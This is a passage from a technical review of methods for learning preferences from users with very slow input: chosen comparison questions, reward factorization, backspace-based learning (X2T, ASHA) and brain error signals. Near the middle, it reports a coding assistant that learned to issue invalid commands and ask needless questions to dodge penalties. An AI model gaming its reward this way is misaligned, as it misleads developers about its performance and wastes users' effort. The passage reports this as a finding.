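This is highest at p = 0.5, so the software looks for the question whose answer it can least predict. But a choice between two identical drives is also unpredictable, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a pair always gets the top score. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the computer's search tended to settle on other pairs.

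They replaced it with expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the answer and the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

The second term is high when the person can hardly decide between the options. If the options are identical, it cancels the first term, so the question scores 0 bits. A question scores 1 bit if it splits the remaining lists in half and the person can answer it with certainty.

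Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres a second. A robot using volume removal would ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. Suppose that each metre per second away from the preferred speed lowers an option's Bradley-Terry score by 1. The answer then gives about 0.007 bits of information, because the person can barely tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 2 and 8 gives about 0.76 bits, but volume removal rates both questions equally.

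Fifteen people tried both methods in simulations and 12 tried them with a real robot. Each answered 15 questions of each kind without knowing which was which. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The formula avoids hard questions only if the software's model of the person's judgement is realistic. If the model assumes that readers always notice a dangerous dose, the software will rate that comparison as easy. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information, and the robot stops asking when even the best remaining question scores below zero. For a slow user, the penalty is mostly for time, so the robot should stop much sooner.

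### Describing a person with a few weights

A robot designer can list the features that matter, such as speed and distance. It is harder to list everything that people like or dislike in a chatbot's answers. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn the features from many people's choices instead:

1. **Collect overlapping comparisons.** Many people judge the same pairs of answers. Their choices form a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair.
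2. **Find a few base reward functions.** An algorithm looks for a small number of patterns that, mixed in different proportions, come close to reproducing every row. A neural network then learns to score any new answer on each pattern. One pattern might turn out to be formality and another length.
3. **Give the new user a weight for each function.** The user's reward for an answer is λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J, where each φ is the answer's score on a base function and each λ is how much the user cares about it. The base functions stay fixed, so the user's answers only have to determine the weights. Before the first answer, all the weights are zero.
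4. **Ask about whatever is least certain.** The software generates two answers that differ as much as possible in the direction where the weights are least certain. After each choice it fits the weights again, using the Bradley-Terry model.
5. **Adjust the output.** The assistant can write several answers and deliver the one with the highest reward, or use the reward to steer the wording as it writes. The language model itself needs no retraining.

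The fourth step uses a running measure of how precisely the software has estimated each weight. If two answers differ by d on only one base function, the person's reply adds p(1 − p)d² to the precision of that function's weight. Suppose the first three questions all contrast a funny answer with a serious one, with d = 1 and p = 0.5. Precision for humour rises from its starting value of 0.02 to 0.77, while precision for formality stays at 0.02. The next pair should therefore differ in formality and be about equally funny. Because the gain in precision grows with d², this rule also tends to avoid near-identical options.

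### Results with simulated and real users

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users. For one dataset, GPT-4o played 84 people with two traits each, such as preferring concise and humorous answers. After 5 answers from a new simulated user, the personalised output beat the ordinary output 77% of the time, rising to 83% after 10 answers and 85% after 20. The method needed more than 40 answers to random questions to match what it learned from 15 answers to chosen questions. A reward model trained on a single user's answers, without base functions, needed over 500.

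Shenfeld and colleagues relied on simulation because few datasets contain many people's judgements of the same pairs. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) now provides a small dataset of this kind for app screens. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs, which took each of them 2.5 to 4 hours.

The test with real people involved 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard or MIT. Each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights, and the other 15 were between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default one. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

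This is encouraging, but the test had no group with random questions, so it can't show that choosing the questions helped. It also didn't include answers rewritten in one style for everybody. If most of the volunteers just wanted GPT-4o to be more concise, shortening everyone's answers might have worked nearly as well.

### How much choosing the questions saves

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, compared chosen and random questions in a test with real people. Their method, UserAlign, needs no earlier comparisons from other users. When someone asks what to cook for dinner, for example, it generates 20 possible answers and uses a general-purpose text model to describe each with 64 numbers. It represents the user's preferences as weights on those numbers. It shows the user the answer that currently looks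 best, next to the rival that could beat it by the most under any weights not yet ruled out. After each choice, it rules out all the weights that disagree with the choice. It can stop once no rival could be much better.

The 960 participants answered a fixed number of questions about either food or images of video-game heroes, some playing a character and others following their own tastes. In all four combinations, the answer UserAlign picked after half the questions beat the default answer at least as often as the one picked after the full number of random questions. Choosing questions instead of asking random ones therefore cut the number needed by about half.

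| Test | Who answered | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, chatbot answers | simulated users | 15 | over 40 for the same accuracy |
| Pădurean and colleagues, food, own tastes | people | 79% wins after 5, 86% after 10 | 73% after 5, 77% after 10 |
| Pădurean and colleagues, images, own tastes | people | 80% wins after 10, 82% after 20 | 78% after 10, 79% after 20 |

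With 120 sessions per condition, the 9-point gap for food after 10 questions could just about be due to chance, and the 3-point gap for images easily could be.

UserAlign would work poorly for the German man. It treats every choice as error-free, so one wrong selection can make it discard the weights that describe him. If each answer has an 86.6% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 24% of the time. The software would rarely detect a mistake, because with 64 weights to adjust, some combination will usually fit any ten answers. UserAlign also starts from scratch with each new request, so he would have to compare ten pairs of recipes for each dinner suggestion.

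*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a much larger saving, using simulated raters scoring 100 items. Its method, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items as in a chess tournament and needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing needed over 17,500 to outperform it. Despite its name, Swiss InfoGain scores a pair by p(1 − p), which is half the volume-removal score and ignores whether a person could answer. This does little harm when ranking items, since neighbouring items are the hardest to separate. But the simulated raters never got tired, and a person answering once a minute would take about 42 hours to make 2,500 comparisons.

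### Forty-two answers

Reward factorization needs much less feedback from the user. In one of their simulations, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than about six base functions. Suppose an assistant must place each of a user's six weights at one of eight levels, from strong dislike to strong liking. If all the levels are equally likely, that takes 3 bits per weight, or 18 bits in total. The German man's yes/no answers carried at most 0.43 bits each, so he would have to give at least 42. Listening to 42 pairs of chatbot answers, at two minutes a pair, would take 84 minutes, which fits within one of his two-hour sessions.

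He would need more answers if he sometimes made mistakes. He would need at least 53 if he judged correctly 95% of the time, and about 450 if he were no more accurate than the typical rater in the previous section.

By the same arithmetic, a profile built from 15 answers must be rough. The volunteers' profiles had eight weights, and 15 yes/no answers carry at most 15 bits, or less than 2 bits per weight. If the German man answered through his speller, the 15 answers would carry at most 6.5 bits, too few to establish whether he liked or disliked each of the eight qualities. Most of the assistant's profile of him would then come from the base functions, and therefore from other people.

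### Users unlike the training population

Some preferences match no base function. For example, a switch user might like answers that end with a yes-or-no question. If the answer that ends this way is also the shorter one in 70% of the pairs they see, they will choose the shorter answer 70% of the time, and the fitted weights will show a mild liking for brevity. Asking more questions only makes this wrong estimate more precise, and the assistant will still choose the wrong answer in the other 30% of cases.

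This problem may have affected the trial with volunteers. Some participants preferred the personalised answers almost every time, while others had almost no preference. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their base functions, learned from people simulated by GPT-4o, covered too few qualities to improve the answers for everyone.

The method can do poorly even for new users who resemble those it was trained on. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) retested it on PersonalLLM, a set of simulated users, in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The method predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users from the same population, well below the 90.5% of a single reward model shared by everyone. Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but a difference this large is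 hard to dismiss. They attribute the gap to the original method estimating each person's weights in isolation, without using what it has learned about how weights vary between people. Their own method uses this information and reached 95.1%.

PersonalLLM makes the task easier than it would be with real people. According to *PAFO* (2026), PersonalLLM scores answers for each simulated user by combining a personal list of weights with a set of existing reward scores, so the central assumption of reward factorization is true by construction. On PRISM, a collection of real people's choices, the method of Lee and colleagues predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, compared with 60.2% for the shared model. The large gains in prediction have so far come from simulated users.

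Starting from other people's preferences can also work worse than starting from nothing. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) simulated students who each asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between two answers each time. For students with new kinds of profile, learning from each student alone removed 30% of the avoidable loss from showing poorly suited answers, while two methods that started everyone from the population's average removed only 23%. Their own method, CODuel, which starts from a mixture of the preference patterns found in earlier students and allows for variation around each one, removed 48%.

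CODuel checks whether borrowed assumptions improve its predictions. In every session, it predicts each choice twice, once with the borrowed assumptions and once from the current student's answers alone. It uses the borrowed assumptions only while they have predicted better across past sessions. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, borrowing without this check increased the loss by 13% compared with learning alone. Adding the check eliminated this increase.

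But the check works on averages, so if borrowing helps most people, it stays on even for someone it harms. That person has to rely on another part of CODuel, which reserves some probability that a new user is unlike anyone seen before. After n users, this probability is at least 20/(20 + n), or about 6% after 300 users. An unusual user may therefore have to supply more evidence as the system serves more typical users.

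At 6%, the odds are 15 to 1 against the user being an outsider, and making them even takes log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits of evidence. Suppose the borrowed patterns predict each of the user's choices with 75% confidence but are right only half the time. Each answer then supplies about 0.21 bits on average, so by this rough calculation, reaching even odds takes about 19 answers, most of a 24-question session. With the German man's error rate, the software would have to lower its confidence to 68% to allow for misfires, and reaching even odds would take about 38 answers.

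Lee and colleagues' uncertainty estimate for each user doesn't solve this problem. It combines the uncertainties of the user's individual comparisons so that the total shrinks with every new comparison, even if the answers contradict each other. A low estimate may therefore just mean that the user has answered many questions.

Repeating a few questions would be more revealing. If the German man had a firm preference, his answers to the same question asked twice would agree about 77% of the time, given his misfires. If they agreed that often but the assistant predicted them no better than chance, he would be answering consistently on the basis of something the base functions don't measure. If his repeated answers agreed only half the time, the more likely causes would be a failing signal or options he couldn't tell apart. Ten repeats would add almost a quarter to his 42 answers, but without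 them the assistant couldn't tell whether its predictions failed because his preferences were unusual or because his switch was faulty.

Researchers have started to check how well these methods serve minorities. *PAFO* defines the minority as the 15% of simulated users whose preferences others share least. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives people whose preferences are hard to learn more influence during training. *P-GenRM* (2026) found almost no disadvantage for small groups in PRISM, with an accuracy of 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every choice did. That is reassuring about small groups within the data, but it is little evidence about people whose kind of preference is missing from the data. Extra weight in training can't help those people either.

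### When preferences change

The 42 answers describe the user's preferences at one time. CODuel assumes that preferences stay fixed during a session, and Puech and colleagues offer no guarantee if those preferences drift. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) followed three people through six or seven sessions with software that generates interfaces and asks for input. Several of their preferences about how the software should ask for input had settled by the second session. But one person's preferences about fidelity changed in the fifth session and another's in the seventh, because these preferences depended on the task and its stage. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat all weights as equally permanent.

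To see what drift costs, suppose that each of the six weights has a 10% chance every month of jumping to one of the other seven levels. Keeping track of one weight takes

H(0.1) + 0.1 × log₂ 7 = 0.47 + 0.28 = 0.75 bits a month

All six weights together take 4.5 bits, so after his first 42 answers the German man would have to give at least 11 more each month. More than 60% of that effort would go into finding out whether each weight had changed, and the rest into learning the new levels. If a user could start the exchange by signaling "ask me again", the assistant could skip much of this checking.

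Without such a signal, the assistant must decide how long to keep using old answers. If it keeps them all, a real change of mind will look like inconsistency, and the fitted weight will fall between the old preference and the new one. If it drops them after three months, a user who gives 11 answers a month will never have more than 33 on record, fewer than the 42 needed for a full profile.

### One written rule or many comparisons

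An instruction that a person spells out can sometimes replace a series of comparisons. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested this for assistive robots intended for people with paralysis. There were 153 possible pairs of settings to compare, and participants completed only about 41 within the 30-minute limit. Describing their preferences in their own words took participants about two minutes longer than filling in a questionnaire, but they found it less mentally and physically demanding.

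This is good evidence against asking about every pair, but not against asking a few chosen questions. The 153 pairs come from 18 settings, and a knockout tournament finds the best setting in 17 comparisons. Participants could also give their descriptions by speech or text, and a sentence takes far more effort for someone who spells one letter a minute.

Shenfeld and colleagues found the opposite in a simulation based on PRISM, whose participants had each written instructions for a chatbot. Answers that followed these instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, while reward factorization won 76.7% of the time after 5 comparisons and 80.2% after 10. However, a language model played the users, working from a full profile that included their values, age and habits. The written instructions were only part of that profile, so comparisons could reveal things about the simulated user that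 the instructions left out.

The German man could spell out a rule the length of his request for eye gel in roughly half the time it would take him to listen to 42 pairs. A user can also state a rule about something that no base function measures, such as ending with a yes/no question. But rules cover only the preferences that the user thinks of and can express. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* uses comparisons partly because they can reveal preferences that people find hard to describe.

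An assistant could also save time by asking about a preference directly, as in "Do you like formal answers?", instead of reading out two examples. It could base these questions on labels like those Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 write for their base functions. GPT-4 looked at the answers that scored highest and lowest on each function and produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The German man's earlier eye-movement system took nine seconds a question, and at that speed 42 direct questions would take just over six minutes. The labels may be inaccurate, and people don't always choose what they say they like, so the assistant should check a few of the replies with full comparisons. The user could use the time saved to spell out a rule for anything the labels had missed.

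## Interfaces that learn from a backspace or one button press

Answering comparisons and spelling out rules both take time that a slow user could spend talking. Implicit feedback, such as deleting a wrong word, adds no work. X2T (2021) is a typing interface that learns from the backspace key, and ASHA (2022) is a robot arm that learns from one button press after each attempt. Both systems have to interpret inaction, and they can easily get it wrong when the user is tired.

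### How X2T learns from a deletion

Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *X2T*, added a learning layer on top of an ordinary typing interface, which they call the default interface. In their main experiment, the user looks at one of eight words on a screen. The default interface estimates from a webcam picture where the user is looking. X2T then goes through three steps:

1. **Choose a word.** A reward model estimates, for each word, the chance that the user would leave it in place. X2T multiplies this by the default interface's probability for the word and types the word with the highest product.
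2. **Record the response.** A deletion counts as 0 and no deletion counts as 1.
3. **Update the reward model.** X2T adjusts the model slightly so that it predicts the recorded 0s and 1s better.

The table shows one update for three words, using invented numbers. The learning step is much larger than a real system would use, and the percentages are rounded.

| Word | Default interface | Reward model | Combined | Combined after a deletion | Combined after no deletion |
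|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 50% | 30% | 43% | 66% | 28% |
| window | 30% | 60% | 51% | 28% | 68% |
| warm | 20% | 10% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

If X2T types "window" and the user deletes it, the reward model's estimate for "window" falls from 60% to 36%. Its estimate for "water" rises from 30% to 51%, because the model assumes that exactly one word on the screen is right. X2T then types "water" the next time it gets the same gaze input.

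The user's response carries at most one bit about whether the word was right, and less as the interface improves. If the interface is right 60% of the time, a perfectly reliable response carries 0.97 bits. If the interface is right 95% of the time, the response carries 0.29 bits. Learning therefore slows as the interface improves, but by then less of it is needed.

### Results with gaze, handwriting and an implant

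Twelve people, with an average age of 21, tried the gaze version. Each made 250 selections with the default interface to give the reward model initial data, then 250 with X2T and 250 more with the default interface, in varying order. X2T chose the intended word more often than the default interface did for 10 of the 12. It helped least where the default interface already worked well.

X2T helped mostly by staying about as accurate as it was at the start of the session, while the default interface got worse, probably because people moved their heads or the light changed. Gao and colleagues calibrated the default interface only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether X2T beats regular recalibration. X2T does avoid the interruptions that recalibration causes.

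A selection took about four seconds. At one selection a minute, the same 500 selections would take more than eight hours, or about four of the German man's two-hour sessions.

The handwriting test used stored samples from 60 people, which the researchers distorted to make them harder to read. Software supplied the deletions in place of the writers. X2T again beat a default interface trained on other people's writing. In a check on four of the writers, a model trained on one person's writing correctly identified at most 6% of another's characters. That is close to chance for 27 characters and surprisingly low for ordinary letters, so the distortion may have lowered the accuracy.

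The last test involved one person with electrodes on the surface of the brain, who chose among four buttons. X2T picked the right button 60.7% of the time and the default interface 46.3%, which the transfer-rate formula converts to 0.41 and 0.15 bits per selection. But the default interface had learned from older recordings and never chose the top button. The researchers also scored the default interface on brain signals that the person had produced while using X2T. Software supplied the deletions in this test too, so the result shows the value of recent training data but is little evidence of how well X2T learns from a person's own backspaces.

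### Users adapt to the interface too

People change how they use an interface as it changes. Gao and colleagues tested for this by replaying the webcam pictures from the gaze study. When they trained and ran X2T on pictures recorded while people used the default interface, it did worse than it had in the live sessions. When they ran the default interface on pictures recorded while people used X2T, it did worse than X2T had.

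They conclude that people had adapted their gaze specifically to X2T. The first comparison supports some kind of adaptation. The second is weaker evidence, because X2T would probably beat the default interface on the same pictures even if nobody had adapted. A better check would test whether the default interface read the X2T pictures any better than its own. Participants did not report improving significantly more with X2T than with the default interface.

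The home study of the man with the speech implant is a clearer case. Card and colleagues let him speak however he liked, and he switched from making sounds to silently mouthing the words, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute, while the software kept retraining on his new signals. In copying tests, the software was slightly less accurate with silent speech, getting 96.5% of words right instead of over 99%.

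Because the user and the interface adapt to each other, stored recordings are a poor guide to how a new interface will perform, and a software update can undo some of what the user has learned. A person who makes one selection a minute would take a long time to relearn it.

### One press after each attempt

*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used even sparser feedback to control a simulated seven-jointed robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. It is close to impossible to learn to move the arm and interpret someone's eyes at the same time from one bit of feedback per attempt. In simulations, a standard learning method that started from scratch never succeeded. ASHA therefore splits the problem in two.

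The robot first practises without the user. In the light-switch task, it learns to push each of five switches, guided by scores its designers wrote. It also learns to represent each task as a code of three numbers, so choosing a code is enough to produce a whole movement.

Once the user joins in, a second network learns to turn webcam pictures of the user's eyes into one of these codes. Each attempt lasts up to 13 seconds, and the user presses a button to report success or failure. If time runs out without a press, ASHA records a failure, whereas X2T counts the lack of feedback as approval.

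A report of failure says that the robot did the wrong thing but not what it should have done. Hindsight relabelling fills this gap. Suppose the user wants the left switch, and the robot pushes the wrong one twice before getting it right:

1. After the success, the software notes which switch moved and takes it as the user's goal.
2. It assumes that the user had the same goal during the two failures.
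3. For every moment of all three attempts, it works out what the practised robot would have done to reach the left switch.
4. It trains the gaze network to produce those movements from the eye pictures recorded at those moments.

Each attempt has up to 200 time steps, so one report of success can label about 600 moments of gaze instead of 200. The press carries at most one bit. The rest of the information comes from the robot's record of its actions and the assumption that the user didn't change their mind.

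Chen and colleagues measured what this adds with simulated users.

| Method | Success with switches | Success with bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of code | 19% | 44% |
| Calibrated once, no further learning | 50% | 53% |
| ASHA without relabelled failures | 54% | 55% |
| ASHA | 83% | 79% |

Without the relabelled failures, ASHA did little better than an interface that had stopped learning.

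Twelve people then used their gaze to push light switches and to reach for bottles on a shelf, sometimes after opening a sliding door. They made 50 attempts with each method, which took about 11 minutes. ASHA raised the success rate for most of them in both tasks. It also learned to push a switch that the calibration had left out. ASHA could learn from different gaze strategies, such as one person staring at the target and another looking as far left or right as possible. Only three expert users tried the third task, turning a valve to a chosen angle, and they succeeded about 80% of the time.

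The button presses agreed with the software's record in 98% of attempts. But these were short sessions with assigned targets, so participants had no reason to change their minds. At home, a tired user who wants the lamp on the left might settle for the one on the right after two failures and report success. Relabelling would then treat all three attempts as aimed at the lamp on the right, teaching the robot that looking left means that lamp.

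ASHA also learns nothing from a task that never succeeds. After five failed attempts at a task, the software discarded them and moved on. This happened in 20% of switch tasks and 6% of bottle tasks across all the methods tested. A user with a very poor signal would lose the most feedback this way.

### When silence counts as approval

X2T treats every word that the user leaves in place as correct. In the gaze study this was nearly true, since people deleted errors and kept correct words in 98.6% of interactions. Someone who finds each deletion tiring will let more errors pass. Let m be the share of errors the user lets pass and f the share of correct words the user deletes by mistake. If a guess is right with probability p, the chance that it stays on the screen is

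(1 − f)p + m(1 − p) = m + (1 − m − f)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives this formula for yes/no labels in general. When m and f are the same for all words, a guess that is more likely to be right is also more likely to stay if m + f is less than 1, and less likely to stay if m + f is more than 1. If m + f equals 1, deletions carry no information.

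Gao and colleagues tested this indirectly by flipping some of the recorded feedback at random. X2T beat the default interface over a wide range of error rates and fell behind only when half the labels were wrong (m + f = 1). If the German man had deleted words through his speller, his 86.6% accuracy would have made m + f about 0.27, leaving plenty of information to learn from.

Even a tolerable error rate slows learning. Suppose m is 0.3 and f is 0.05, and one guess is right 80% of the time and another 60%. The first stays on the screen 82% of the time and the second 69%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, so detecting it takes about twice as many selections.

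Preserving the order isn't enough for X2T, because it multiplies the reward model's estimates by the default interface's probabilities. Suppose that for a certain gaze, one word is right 90% of the time and another 10%, but the default interface gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. With perfect feedback, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so X2T corrects the default interface's mistake. With m at 0.3 and f at 0.05, the reward model estimates 88.5% and 36.5%. The products are then 0.18 and 0.29, so the wrong word scores higher.

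If m and f are known, software could undo this by subtracting m from each estimate and dividing the result by 1 − m − f. It could measure both by having the user copy a few known words, though people may delete more carefully during a test than when they are tired.

This repair fails when tired users leave some wrong words uncorrected more often than others. Suppose a blurry gaze means "tea" 60% of the time and "drink" 40%. If the interface types "drink" when a tired user meant "tea", they leave it 80% of the time because it is close enough. If it types "tea" when they meant "drink" and wanted water, they leave it only 10% of the time because they would get the wrong thing. They delete either word 5% of the time when it is correct.

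| Word typed | How often it is right | Errors the user lets pass | How often it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 60% | 10% | 61% |
| drink | 40% | 80% | 86% |

m + f is below 1 for each word, but the order has reversed. More data would only increase the reward model's confidence that "drink" is the better guess. The user would make fewer deletions, which X2T counts as success, but a carer would have to ask what kind of drink.

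A faulty switch does less harm than this kind of fatigue. Menon and colleagues prove that if both kinds of error have the same rate for each word, and that rate is below one half, a word that is usually wrong can't appear to be usually right. The rate can vary from word to word. A switch that misfires equally in both directions meets that condition, but a tired user who skips corrections doesn't, because m rises while f stays the same.

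### How often one man corrected his text

The home study gives a rough idea of how large m can get. The implant decoded 53.3% of the man's sentences perfectly, and he repaired another 12.9%, little more than a quarter of the faulty ones. If the software had counted every unrepaired sentence as correct, m would have been about 0.72. He might have repaired more if he had not been able to rate sentences instead.

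He also corrected some wrong sentences and not others. In written answers that Card and colleagues published, he says he normally tries to fix a sentence with one mistake but skips those that are completely ruined. A system that treated silence as approval would have recorded many of the worst sentences as correct. He says he began checking one-mistake sentences every time after the researchers told him how important it was, so a single conversation can change how a user gives feedback.

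The design of the correction screen matters too. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. The man spent an average of 19 seconds per correction with the earliest version and 62 seconds with the latest, which let him replace, add, delete or type single words. The share of sentences that were fully correct after he edited them rose from 40% to 59%. He still sometimes left errors to save time.

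Card and colleagues avoided mistaking the participant's fatigue for approval by training the decoder only on sentences he had confirmed as correct and sentences he had been asked to say. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that the decoder learns less from sentences it handles badly.

Confirming every word would be too slow for someone who makes one selection a minute. The software could instead ask about a random one in 20 of the surviving words, which would take about three minutes of every hour. After 20 hours of typing, it would have 60 answers. If a fifth of the surviving words were wrong, an error rate estimated from those answers would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true rate. That is accurate enough to spot a serious problem, but 60 answers are far too few to estimate m for each word.

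### Newer systems that learn from edits

Several recent methods try to get more information from a correction than a single 0 or 1. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies a version of hindsight relabelling to chatbots. For example, a user who asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence may complain. The software then checks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint first, and trains the model accordingly. One complaint can therefore correct every word of the answer separately, but the user has to write the complaint.

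*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that puts a user's edits into words. In one example, the user removes two people from a list of invitations, and the assistant notes that the two people the user kept are both faculty members. The assistant could infer a useful rule from these deletions, but the user may have kept those names for another reason or stopped editing before reaching them.

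Results from learning this way are mixed. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi trained models on the feedback implied by people's follow-up messages to chatbots. Using the content of those messages helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compared several ways of learning from edited text and found that no single method was always best, but a simple combination of them worked best in both areas tested.

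Code editors use this kind of feedback on a much larger scale. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, one that the programmer doesn't accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

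0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Here silence counts as rejection. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two shows that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to read.

A slow typist would need a different threshold. If a suggestion takes three seconds to read and saves a minute of typing, it is worth showing whenever p is above 5%.

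Acceptance can also mislead. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, aiming for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much accepted text programmers keep, so a suggestion they accept and later delete no longer looks like a success.

A model can exploit any gap in how software counts feedback. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues trained a coding assistant on users' responses to its work, with part of the reward based on the edits it made. They originally discarded examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command. The assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

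The developers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. A typing aid trained to avoid deletions could also learn to ask unnecessary questions. Each one could take a slow user a minute to answer, even though deletions would still go down.

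## Brain error signals used as a reward

The brain reacts to a mistake within about half a second, whether or not the person can press a key. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up this reaction, called the error-related potential (ErrP). Software that uses this signal as a reward can learn from a user who only watches. This would suit people who need a minute to make each deliberate correction. But the reaction is hard to read, and the user can't easily suppress it.

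### Reading a single reaction

In the early 1990s, researchers found that when people made a mistake in a fast key-pressing task, the voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dipped 50 to 200 milliseconds later. Similar responses appear when people watch another person, or a machine they don't control, make a mistake. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, report that most such interfaces use observed mistakes because they are the simplest to set up. The timing of the response varies a lot. People watching a cursor produced peaks at about 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds, while people watching a robot produced peaks at 300 and 400. The reviewers looked for a typical response shape for each kind of error and didn't find one.

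Other brain activity largely hides a single reaction. Researchers can see its shape by averaging many trials, but a working interface has to judge each reaction as it comes, so it needs a classifier trained on labelled examples, usually from the same user. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) took the signal from eight electrodes between 200 and 800 milliseconds after each movement of a device. This gave 312 numbers, which they reduced to about 36. The classifier used these to label each movement "error" or "correct". The user gave no explicit feedback, but did have to pay attention and know what the device should be doing.

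### Teaching a cursor and two robot arms

Twelve able-bodied volunteers taught three devices: a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated robot arm with 13 positions, and a real arm with the same layout. Only the volunteer knew the target. Each volunteer first watched about 350 movements, a fifth of them wrong, to calibrate the classifier. This took 25 minutes on average.

The device then started again with random moves and had 100 actions to learn each target. Its only reward was the decoded reaction to each move.

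| Device | Reactions decoded correctly | Targets reached in 100 actions | Targets reached with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 73.8% | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Simulated arm | 72.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| Real arm | 74.3% | 12.8 | 2.3 |

Results varied widely between people around these averages, and the classifier decoded one volunteer's reactions to the simulated arm no better than chance. The classifier doesn't seem to have relied on eye movements. After calibration with targets at the top and bottom, the arms learned targets on the left and right about as well. When Iturrate and colleagues used the same classifier settings to tell one direction of movement from another, accuracy was at chance level.

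### Why frequent misreadings don't prevent learning

The devices used Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. The software keeps a score, Q, for each move in each position, starting at zero. After every move it updates the score:

new Q = Q + α × [r + γ × (best score in the next position) − Q]

The reward r was −1 if the classifier detected an error and +1 otherwise. The learning rate α was 0.1, and the discount factor γ, which sets the weight of later rewards, was 0.4.

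Suppose the target is on the right and the cursor moves left from the fifth square. If the classifier detects the error, the score for "left" falls from 0 to −0.1. If the cursor later makes the same move and the classifier misses the error, the score rises to 0.01, assuming the best score in the next square is still 0, so one missed error cancels one detected error.

Correct readings outweigh wrong ones in the long run because there are more of them. If the classifier is right with probability p, a good move earns an average reward of 2p − 1 and a bad move earns the negative of that. At 73.8%, the averages are +0.48 and −0.48. At 50%, both are zero and the device learns nothing. If the classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate differ, good moves still earn more on average as long as the two rates add up to less than 1, the same condition as for deletions in X2T.

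Averaging doesn't help a system that acts on each reaction separately. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an early speller that cancelled a letter whenever it detected an error signal. This didn't improve performance, which the speller's designers attributed to the classifier's low accuracy. If a speller gets 90 letters out of 100 right and classifies reactions with 73.8% accuracy, it will cancel about 7 of the 10 wrong letters and 24 of the 90 correct ones.

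### Seventeen bits and seven choices

If the decoder is equally likely to misread either kind of reaction, a reaction decoded with 73.8% accuracy carries at most 1 − H(0.738) = 0.17 bits, so 100 actions supply at most 17 bits. The cursor moved about every 2.35 seconds, which limits the rate to 4.3 bits a minute, compared with 1 bit for someone who gives one perfect yes/no answer a minute.

As with X2T, the rate falls as the device improves. The software always made at least a fifth of its moves at random, so even a fully trained cursor would go the wrong way about 10% of the time. At that point each reaction would carry about 0.06 bits, and three-quarters of the detected errors would be false alarms. This happens even though Iturrate and colleagues found that decoding accuracy held steady as errors became rarer.

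The software needed little information to steer the cursor. With the target at the right-hand end, it had to choose between left and right in seven squares, since the cursor could only move right from the left-hand end. That takes 7 bits if the software learns each square separately, as Q-learning does. But the target was always at one end of the row or the other, so software with this fact built in would need only 1 bit. A majority vote of the reactions to any 11 moves would pick the correct end about 96% of the time, after less than half a minute.

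The robot arms had a harder task. Specifying the best of four moves in each of 12 positions takes up to 24 bits, though less in practice because some moves are impossible and others are equally good. At 72.5% accuracy, 100 reactions carry at most 15 bits. The arms' routes to the practice targets ended up about twice as long as necessary, compared with 1.2 times for the cursor. Random moves probably also did more harm with four directions to choose from.

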